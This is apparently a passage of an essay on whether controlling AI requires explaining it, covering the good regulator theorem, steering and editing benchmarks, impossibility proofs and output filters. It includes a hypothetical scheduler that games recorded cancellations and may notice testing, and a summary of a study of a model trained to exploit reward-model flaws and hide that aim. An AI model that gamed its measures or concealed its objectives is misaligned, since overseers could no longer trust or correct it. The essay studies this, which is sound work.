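The hospital's staff can learn how to change the booking by raising the forecast of free beds and checking whether the scheduler still moves the hip patient. They don't have to learn anything about the network inside to do this. People often claim that nobody can control what they don't understand. For Aguirre this is true by definition, because his list of what makes control meaningful includes understanding what the system is doing and why. Chin and colleagues' four requirements don't include explaining the system's internals, although their control loop does need someone or something to sense what is going on.

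### Each without the other

Surgeons have operated on patients under general anaesthesia since the 1840s, but scientists still don't fully agree on how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Anaesthetists keep a patient at the right depth by watching the patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure and adjusting the dose. They know how patients respond to each dose and which signs come before trouble. This knowledge connects inputs to outputs but largely leaves out the mechanism between them.

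Meteorologists, by contrast, know enough physics to forecast a storm days ahead but can't turn it away, because nothing they could do to the atmosphere is strong enough. The hospital's engineers would be in a similar position if they worked out exactly why the scheduler moves hip patients but couldn't retrain it under the supplier's contract.

Conant and Ashby (1970) argue in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that steering by feedback, which they call error-controlled regulation, always leaves some variation. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain responds to a drop in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. Regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance can in principle leave no variation. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body reacts early enough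 that the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

A night manager who opens extra beds once the ward is full is using error control. If she opens them when she hears that a coach has crashed on the motorway, she is responding to the cause. She then has to know what fills the ward, but she doesn't need to know how the scheduler works.

### The good regulator theorem

People often cite Conant and Ashby's main result as proof that control requires understanding. In their setting, an event in the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. The probabilities of the events are fixed. A regulator is a rule that gives, for each event, the probability of each response. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes *Z* have the lowest possible entropy,

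*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and increases as outcomes become more varied. Their theorem states that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same event. In other words, there is a mapping from events to responses. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events seen through that mapping.

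The proof is short. Suppose half of all mornings are calm, and the theatres then finish on time whatever the manager does. The other half are busy, and the theatres finish on time only if she calls in a spare team. If she tosses a coin on busy mornings to decide whether to call one, the theatres finish on time on three days in four, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If she always calls a team, it is zero. In general, if a regulator's responses to one event lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever of those outcomes is more common overall. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, such as calling either of two equally good spare teams, but always choosing the same one is simpler and works just as well,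 which leaves one response for each event.

This is much weaker than the claim in the title. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, such as the manager who tosses a coin between two good teams, though they call these regulators "unnecessarily complex". The theorem's definition of a model is also very loose. If the manager called a team every morning without checking whether it was busy, her policy would still count as a model, because it maps every event to the same response. Low entropy also doesn't mean good results, since the entropy would be zero if the theatres finished three hours late every day.

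Even a regulator that varies its responses needs only a rule such as "if the morning is busy, call the team". It doesn't need to represent why some mornings are busy. No one has to build or understand the model either, because Conant and Ashby allow that it may develop as people improve the regulator.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement that covers every good regulator. A regulator counts as good if, from at least some starting states, it keeps conditions within an acceptable range indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can always interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as new readings arrive. But these beliefs depend on the observer's choice of interpretation and may be trivial, and people can use a thermostat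 to heat a room without interpreting it this way.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) expresses doubt that the original theorem is of much immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether knowing a network's internals helps people control it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

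Researchers who want to correct a language model's mistake might expect to start by finding where the model stores it. Causal tracing is one way to look. For example, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a 92% probability as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". If researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then rerun the noisy version with the original internal values restored at one place in the network. If the probability recovers, that place carries information about the fact.

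The editing method ROME changes the parameters of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its designers used average tracing results to decide which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, then used ROME at each of several layers to replace the true answer with a false one.

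Tracing barely helped predict which edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that edits worked at nearly every layer. On average they achieved 99% of the greatest possible rise in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This also means an editor rarely needs to know where a fact is stored. Information about the Space Needle passes through many layers on its way to the output, so an edit can override it at a layer that stores little of it. Hase and colleagues also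 designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted some of the success on that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

This result counts against using locations as a guide to editing. A full mechanism might be more useful because, unlike a location, it shows how the parts work together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they show how to change or control the thing being explained.

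### Steering from inside and from outside

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Another language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these marks, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

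They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | Not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| A direction in the model's activity, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| The difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
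| A sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| A sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen because it detects the concept well | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting steered best, even though writing a prompt requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept made detection much better but steering slightly worse. Knowing what a pattern of activity indicates was therefore a poor guide to the effect of strengthening it.

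AxBench may have put internal methods at a disadvantage. The feature labels came from an automatic process that often describes individual words and misses broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains some of the poor results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the benchmark's concepts came from sparse-autoencoder features, which are often very narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that comparing anything with prompting can seem unfair, because developers trained these models specifically to follow instructions. That affects what the comparison shows about interpretability, but a user who only wants control can use the training without understanding what it did to the network.

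Jørgensen and Hansen retested sparse autoencoders with better labels. They matched features to the tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of its forums, the features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, had in AxBench, but prompting still did better. Selecting features without checking their effect on the output worked about as well, so in this experiment the inputs that activated a feature were a good guide to the output it would produce.

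Their result supports the complaint about labels, but the comparison with fine-tuning is weaker. They kept only the topics for which good features existed, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, and LoRA might have too. A user who wants a particular concept may find no feature that matches it.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied how prompts work by comparing a model's activity on the same response with and without the steering instruction. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and hardly any at others, whereas common steering methods apply the same strength at every token. They therefore trained a small intervention to imitate the effect of a prompt, with its strength at each token set by the model's activity there. Applied at every layer, it scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model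 and 0.871 on the smaller one, compared with 1.075 and 0.731 for prompting on the same tests.

This reversed AxBench's ranking and is good evidence that studying a network can improve control over it. Adjusting the push at each token mattered, because an intervention trained the same way but with an equal push at every token scored 1.053 and 0.783, which beat prompting only on the smaller model. Prompting did better, however, when the larger model had to follow instructions about format, succeeding 85.7% of the time compared with 71.9% for the best internal method. Combining prompting with a single-layer version of the intervention succeeded 93.1% of the time.

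The ranking changed again when researchers counted side effects. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the same two models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They checked for the concept and measured effects on abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge, and on social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No internal steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept mark by 1.30 points on the larger model but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a common scale.

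Someone who needs the strongest possible effect might accept that trade-off. The average also weights eleven measures equally, and the methods' rankings vary by measure, so a user who mainly cares about mathematics might choose a different method from one who cares about bias. But for these small models from 2024, nobody has shown that access to the internals gives better control overall than a well-written instruction.

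### When good behaviour in tests is not enough

Yang and colleagues also found that side effects can grow in unfamiliar conditions. They built the interventions from English examples, then tested them on the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually still appeared, but for 11 of the 13 methods they compared, the answers lost more relevance than they had in English. Steering by the difference in average activity lowered the fluency score by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Testing only in English, or checking only for the concept, would have missed this. The researchers found the problem without explaining the network, but only because they thought to test other languages.

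Testing for a difference between goals is harder. Suppose training rewards the theatre scheduler for having few cancellations. It could learn to avoid cancellations, or to avoid *recorded* cancellations. If the testers record every cancellation, both versions will make the same bookings. At the hospital, however, a clerk counts cancellations at six each evening. Just before the count, a scheduler with the second goal could move to the following week any operations that were bound to be cancelled. The earlier tests could not have distinguished the two versions, just as the manager's screen could not reveal the hidden bias in the system that failed the observability test. The problem is worse if the model recognises when it is being tested.

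Williams and colleagues accept that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour but reject a sharp division between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. Well-designed tests use unusual cases and patterns of failure to distinguish one algorithm from another. If the hospital suspected that the scheduler was optimising for recorded cancellations, it could change when cancellations were counted and see whether the bookings changed. An explanation helps partly by suggesting which test to run. Without one, the hospital has to guess among many possible goals.

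In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a goal that they didn't know to look for. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, another network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also exploited some flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this aim.

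Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams had its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, examining the network with sparse autoencoders and writing prompts to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

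The result suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much explaining the network contributes. The successful teams had the training data as well as the parameters, and that data included documents describing the flaws in plain English. A team could learn a great deal from those documents without working out any mechanism. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Four teams are also too few to show that outsiders would usually fail. In later tests, researchers who already knew the model's aim sometimes got it to reveal that aim by making it write the user's side of a conversation. This technique needs no access to the parameters, but it requires more control over the text than an ordinary chat window allows.

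### How much explanation each kind of control needs

The night manager can use a stop command that works from outside the scheduler without knowing how the network works. She only has to recognise in time that something is wrong. To keep a measured outcome on target in familiar conditions, she needs to know how it responds to the inputs she can adjust, as the anaesthetist does. If even one error would be too many, feedback comes too late, so she has to know what causes the error to prevent it.

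Changing one behaviour without affecting others is harder. An explanation could show which other behaviours depend on the same parts of the network, but knowledge of the internals has not yet reliably reduced side effects. The evidence so far therefore favours making the change by the simplest available means and testing widely for side effects. As the experiment in other languages showed, this approach can miss side effects that the tests don't cover.

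People need the most explanation when they rely on a system in untested situations, because they need some reason to believe that whatever produced its good behaviour in the tests will continue to do so. This doesn't require a complete mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that the right level of explanation depends on whether someone wants to control outputs, understand how a system will generalise or detect deception. The successful auditors learned their model's objective without explaining how it computed its answers.

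If the hospital can't get an explanation of this kind, it can use the scheduler only on the kinds of day it has tested the scheduler on, and give the rest to the night manager. This makes the scheduler less useful, and it works only if somebody can recognise an unfamiliar day before the scheduler makes the bookings.

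## What has been proved about the limits of explanation and control

The hospital uses its scheduler only on familiar kinds of day because nobody has explained what it would do on the others. Whether anyone could is a separate question, and several published proofs set limits on explanation and control. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), an impossibility theorem demonstrates that nobody can solve a problem "as described in the claim". How much each result matters therefore depends on how the problem is described, and the description often demands something very strict, such as an explanation with no errors or a checker that is never wrong.

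### The shortest description

The proofs about explanation rely on a measure of complexity that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* bits, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻⁹ programs of at most *N* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 500 can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

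The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, which limits what anyone can certify about a particular system.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces an object, regardless of how long that program takes to run or how hard it is to understand. Consider a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its parameters might fill gigabytes, but the rules of the game, the training program and the random starting values describe it completely, since anyone who repeated the training exactly would get the same network. If a small program generates the starting values, the whole description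 might take a few thousand lines. Reading it still wouldn't show a player why the network gave up a knight. So a low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee an explanation that anybody can use, although a high one does rule out a short exact explanation.

### A simpler function must differ somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*g*), is at most some limit *k*. Its error is either the average or the largest difference between the outputs of *f* and *g*.

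Two quantities describe the trade-off between simplicity and error:

- ε(*k*) is the smallest error that an explanation of at most *k* bits can achieve.
- κ(δ) is the smallest number of bits that an explanation needs to keep its error at or below δ.

Suppose the theatre scheduler uses ten yes-or-no facts to decide whether to move an operation, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. Suppose a 60-bit rule gets all but ten of them right. If all cases are equally common, ε(60) is at most 10/1,024, or just under 1%, and κ(1%) is at most 60 bits. Naming one case out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so the rule plus a list of its ten exceptions is an exact explanation of about 160 bits.

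Rao's *complexity gap theorem* states that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, *f* and *g* must give different outputs for at least one input. If *g* matched *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could be no larger than *K*(*g*). An explanation with no errors therefore needs as many bits as the shortest description of the system.

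However, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation differs from the system in at least one case. For a yes-or-no decision, one wrong answer makes the largest error as large as possible. But if the explanation is wrong in only one of 1,024 equally common cases, its average error is below 0.1%. A patient with any of the other 1,023 cases could still get a short, correct answer.

### Random functions and learned ones

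Very few functions have a short exact explanation, which can be proved by counting. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination of ten yes-or-no facts is a list of 1,024 answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. There are only 2⁵⁰¹ − 1 programs of at most 500 bits, and each computes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 10¹⁵⁷ has an exact description of 500 bits or less. More than 99.9% need at least 1,014 bits, which is almost as long as the list of answers.

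Rao also proves that, for almost every function, an approximate explanation must get at least a quarter of the cases wrong if it is no longer than about 18% of the full list, or roughly 170 bits for the ten facts. Rao claims that this holds unless the explanation is nearly as long as the list, which is too strong. With the ten facts, an explanation could store the answers to 600 of the 1,024 cases and give the other 424 whichever answer is more common among them. It would be wrong in at most 212 cases, or 21%, and would need about 600 bits plus a short program.

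But learned systems are not random functions. Nobody could learn a random function from examples, because knowing the answers to 1,000 cases would give no information about the other 24. If a network does well on unseen cases, it must have picked up some regularity, which makes a shorter description possible. We can therefore infer little from the count about a scheduler that works. We also can't infer that the scheduler's regularities are few or simple enough for a person to follow.

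Rao considers a more realistic class of functions, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the inputs change. One way to explain such a function is to divide each input's range into equal parts and state one output for each resulting cell. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1, the outputs at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. This method then needs 5 cells for one input, 10,000 for four and about 6.6 × 10²⁰ for sixteen.

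Those numbers show how fast one method becomes impractical, but a particular function may have a much shorter explanation. Rao also claims that the error has a lower limit for every function of this kind. This can't be right, because a constant function meets the condition and has a very short exact explanation. Rao shows that the number of cells depends on how real cases vary. If a system has 1,000 inputs but the data vary in only about ten independent ways, the number of cells grows with the tenth power of the precision instead of the thousandth.

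Explaining a single case can be even easier, because the explanation only has to hold for similar cases. Suppose a patient's risk score is 7 and changes by at most one point for each hour's change in the forecast operating time. Then "her score is about 7" is accurate to within half a point for any forecast within half an hour of hers, however complicated the network is elsewhere. Rao claims that local explanations stay nearly as short for larger neighbourhoods of inputs, but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store different outputs for different parts of the neighbourhood. The statement about the patient's score is short and accurate, but it is nearly useless to her because it doesn't explain why the score is high.

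Rao derives a trilemma for regulators from these results, in which no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Rao argues that an unrestricted system can be more complex than any explanation a person could follow. But a capable system need not have high Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible line to the end, given enough time. The theorem also doesn't show that the average error grows with the gap in complexity, so it doesn't rule out explanations that are wrong only very rarely.

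Rao's practical advice doesn't depend on the trilemma. Regulators who demand "full explainability" without stating an acceptable error may be asking for something impossible. Rao recommends that they specify the purpose of an explanation, the cases it must cover and how much error they will accept. For example, a rule for the scheduler could require explanations that correctly predict, in 99% of cases, whether one more free bed would have saved a patient's slot.

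### A bound that includes performance

A hospital might accept a simpler scheduler if it did the job nearly as well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that takes performance into account. They show that a system and its explanation can't meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | How Suzuki and Wang measure it |
|---|---|
| The environment is complex | The average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output |
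| The system performs well | The system gives the right output a high probability |
| People can interpret the explanation | The explanation is short, which is necessary but not sufficient |
| The explanation is completely faithful | A fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output, as precisely as anyone wants |

The last condition rules out mere labels. If an explanation only had to identify a system uniquely, "system 17" would be a completely faithful explanation of the seventeenth system on a list.

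They measure performance by *log perplexity*, which expresses in bits how low a probability the system gives the right output. If that probability is 1/8, the log perplexity is three bits, because 1/8 = (1/2)³. If the probability is 1, the log perplexity is zero.

Let *C*(*y* | *x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the right output *y* from the input *x*, and let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the system gives to *y*. Let *e* be a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on that input, with |*e*| characters of at most *L* bits each. Suzuki and Wang prove that

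−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*

where the constant *c* is the same for every system, input and output. The inequality also holds for averages over many inputs and outputs.

The bound holds because a faithful explanation can be part of a program that produces the right output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the system's probabilities. A standard coding method then gives an output with probability *q* a code of about −log₂ *q* bits, so likelier outputs get shorter codes. The explanation, the code for *y* and a fixed decoding program together reproduce *y* from *x*, so their combined length is at least *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that does this. The extra logarithm covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

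Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of 1,000,000 bits, and the system's average log perplexity is 200,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation must supply about 800,000 bits, and the logarithmic term changes this by only about 40 bits. At seven bits per basic keyboard character, 800,000 bits is about 114,000 characters.

A person could read that much in about an hour and a half at 238 words a minute, the speed that Suzuki and Wang cite. She could hardly memorise it, since the world record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. Whether she would understand it depends on its content. The theorem sets a minimum length but doesn't identify a length at which explanations stop being interpretable. A printout of the parameters would be far longer. Even a small language model, with seven billion parameters compressed to four bits each, takes up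 28 billion bits. Someone who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so she would need about seven years to finish.

Suzuki and Wang point out that the same theorem applies to explanations of the network's mechanism as well as its behaviour, because the internal activity can be counted as part of the output. The bound also holds for long explanations with an obvious pattern, since a program could generate the pattern from a shorter explanation.

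### When the bound requires little

The inequality gives no useful bound for a single yes-or-no decision, because a tiny program can produce the one-bit right output and the constant is larger than that program's length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an exact explanation of why the hip patient lost her slot. The 1,000,000-bit outputs in the example are much longer, at least about 143,000 keyboard characters each. The theorem could matter for explaining the scheduler's behaviour over a whole year, because all the year's bookings could together count as one long output.

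Randomness can also make a long output complex without making it hard to explain. Suppose the right output is the result of a million fair coin tosses. Its complexity is almost certainly close to 1,000,000 bits, but the best possible system gives every sequence the same probability, so its log perplexity is also 1,000,000 bits. Subtracting the log perplexity from the complexity leaves almost nothing for the explanation to supply. This is the right result, because "it tosses a fair coin a million times" is a completely faithful explanation.

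The bound is strongest when outputs are complex but predictable. For example, a system that recites a telephone directory perfectly has no randomness in its output and a log perplexity of zero. But the numbers follow no pattern, so any completely faithful explanation must contain enough information to reproduce them all. Suzuki and Wang prove that the gap between complexity and randomness can be arbitrarily large. The 800,000-bit example assumes a large gap, because no system could have brought its average log perplexity down to 200,000 bits if the outputs had been mostly random.

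The constant allows for the length of the program that interprets the explanation. When a person reads an explanation, that program includes what they already know. "It follows the national guideline for emergency surgery" may be a complete explanation for a surgeon who knows the guideline, but a patient would need the whole guideline. If the interpreter already contains most of the relevant knowledge, the constant could be large enough to cancel the 800,000 bits. The bound therefore matters in practice only when the complexity is large compared with both the randomness and what the reader already knows.

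Nobody has measured that gap for ordinary language or has a practical way to do so. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program can handle language well. Their evidence is that programs did not generate text well enough until large language models arrived. This is a reasonable guess, but we would also expect decades without a short program if one existed and was very hard to find.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, the theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future research. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. A hospital could also replace the scheduler with a simpler model that people can follow, at some loss of performance.

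### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy's 2019 paper makes stronger claims about advanced systems. *Unexplainability* means that, for certain decisions, a system cannot give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable and comprehensible.

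The argument for unexplainability is based on an analogy with lossless compression, which makes a file smaller without losing information. A decision and the model behind it can be written as one long number, and a useful exact explanation would be a shorter version of that number. But no lossless method can shorten every number, because there are not enough shorter numbers to give each one its own.

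This repeats the earlier counting argument, including its gap. It proves that some numbers can't be shortened, but not that a particular system's decision is one of them. Yampolskiy objects that a system limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to reject the best one. That is true if the best decision has no short explanation, but the counting argument doesn't show that it has none. Suzuki and Wang state the missing condition precisely, although nobody can check whether real tasks meet it.

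| Result | What it proves | What would make it a problem for the theatre scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Rao's gap theorem | A much simpler explanation is wrong for at least one input | The scheduler has no exact description short enough for the manager, and she needs one with no errors |
| Suzuki and Wang's inequality | If complex outputs are predictable to a system, a completely faithful explanation of it is long | The complexity of its bookings far exceeds both their randomness and what the manager already knows |
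| Yampolskiy's counting argument | Some numbers have no shorter exact description | The decision to move the hip patient is one of those numbers |

Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility rests partly on another counting argument. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so he concludes that no human could fully understand them. At most, this shows that a person can't hold a complete copy of a larger mind in her head. But a person can understand how a long telephone directory works without memorising every entry.

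The paper also predicts, but does not prove, that people could not grasp a concept that takes an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. IQ ranks people against one another, so it does not directly measure how hard a concept is. Yampolskiy's comparison with explaining quantum physics to a four-year-old makes it plausible that no person could follow some true explanations. But teachers break difficult ideas into steps, and mathematicians use proofs that are too long to hold in mind at once. Whether such methods could let people follow an explanation by a much more capable system is an empirical question.

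Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth, which implies that no agent can completely comprehend itself in a strict deductive sense. Yampolskiy infers that such an agent couldn't explain itself. That may limit how well the scheduler can explain its own decisions, but it doesn't prevent engineers from explaining them by testing the scheduler from outside.

### Deciding in advance whether a program will do harm

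The best-known impossibility argument about control concerns a checker that examines a program before it runs. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) imagine a superintelligence that can run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They argue that strict containment would require simulating such a system, which they consider infeasible in theory and in practice. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

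The argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs stop, while others run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can distinguish them. A modern version of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a program called Halts can say, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop.
2. Write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of a program and asks Halts whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
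3. Give Contrary its own text. If Halts answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If Halts answers no, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Suppose the hospital has a checker that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program would ever delete patient records. For any program *P* and input *x*, we can write a new program that simulates *P* on *x* without giving *P* access to the records, and deletes the records if the simulation stops. This new program deletes the records exactly when *P* stops on *x*. We could therefore use the checker to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

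Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes the records if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that no such number exists. To approve the program, the checker would have to prove that he was right.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the point in the 1950s. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. If a program's actions count as part of its output, "never deletes records" and "always stops when told to" are properties of this kind. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code's text, such as whether it is more than 1,000 lines long, or to whether a program stops within a million steps, since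 a checker can run it for that many steps.

These results hold for ordinary software too. A hospital's booking computer could, with enough memory, run any program, yet staff have controlled such computers for decades by choosing which programs to run and what those programs may access. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent a system is, so it can't show that a superintelligence would be harder to control than a word processor. That claim needs other premises, such as that the system would look for weaknesses in its restrictions.

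### An order that nobody can follow

Yampolskiy gives a much shorter argument in *On Controllability of AI* that complete explicit control, in which a system carries out orders literally, is impossible. Suppose someone gives such a system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not carried out an order, so it fails in both cases.

The argument shows that no system could carry out every possible order. But a perfectly obedient soldier couldn't follow this order either, and no one would conclude that the army had lost control of him. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of attainable goals, and both obeying and disobeying the same order is not an attainable goal. The argument doesn't apply to an order such as "Stop all work in theatre three", which contains no such contradiction.

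Real orders can conflict in more ordinary ways. The board might tell the scheduler never to cancel an operation and never to let a list run past 6 p.m. After a serious emergency, it might be impossible to follow both instructions. The hospital can decide beforehand which one takes priority, but only if someone has noticed the conflict.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, also defines complete control strictly, as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that nobody can attain it. One of the five obstacles Haider cites is incomputability, the kind of limit that Turing found. By that standard, a hospital doesn't have complete control over its surgeons, but it can still schedule them, check their work and stop them from operating.

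### What a cautious checker can do

The halting argument rules out a checker that accepts every safe program, rejects every harmful one and always gives an answer. A checker is possible if it may reject some safe programs. It approves a program if it finds a proof of safety within a fixed time, and otherwise rejects it. If its proof method is sound, it never approves a harmful program. By Rice's theorem it must reject some safe programs, but their owners can rewrite them to make them easier to check.

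Linux already uses this approach in eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the operating system's core. Before a program runs, a checker tries to verify that it will finish and won't access forbidden memory. If the checker can't verify this, it refuses to load the program, even if the program is harmless.

Developers can usually ensure that a learned system halts. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, and developers can limit how many times an agent repeats its loop. But proving something about all possible inputs can still take far too long. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of networks whose units replace negative sums with zero is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never propose a harmful booking.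 A checker that required such a proof would reject every scheduler built on such a model, leaving the hospital without a scheduler.

The hospital can instead use a small, separate program to check each booking before it reaches the database. The program could accept a booking only if the theatre is free, the surgeon has agreed and the patient has had enough notice. It doesn't need a prediction of what the scheduler will do next or a model of how the network works. Engineers can prove that a program this simple enforces its rules, as long as every booking has to pass through it.

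Such a filter can enforce only the rules that people give it. Alfonseca and colleagues were right to include the state of the world in the problem, because whether an action is harmful may depend on facts that no program has. A booking can meet every rule and still put a patient at risk because of an infection that nobody recorded. The filter would also have approved the bookings that gradually lengthened hip patients' waits, since each was acceptable by itself. It could prevent this only if someone thought to add a rule about waiting times across the whole list.

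## Explaining systems that outperform people

Whoever writes the rules in a booking filter must know what a bad booking looks like. This gets harder if the scheduler becomes better at scheduling than anyone in the hospital. A list that looks wrong to the night manager could then be a mistake or a better plan than hers, and she can't tell which from her own judgment. Go players had this experience in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that surprised the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move turned out to be exceptionally strong.

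An explanation would help most when a system outperforms people, but the person who needs it may lack the ideas it depends on. Chess is a good test of whether people can learn those ideas, because programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s and game results show whose ideas were better.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its internal activity, so a system that outperforms people may still use many of their ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result from a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control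 of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. It might also mean that by the deeper layers the network has already used the concepts to choose a move and no longer represents them separately.

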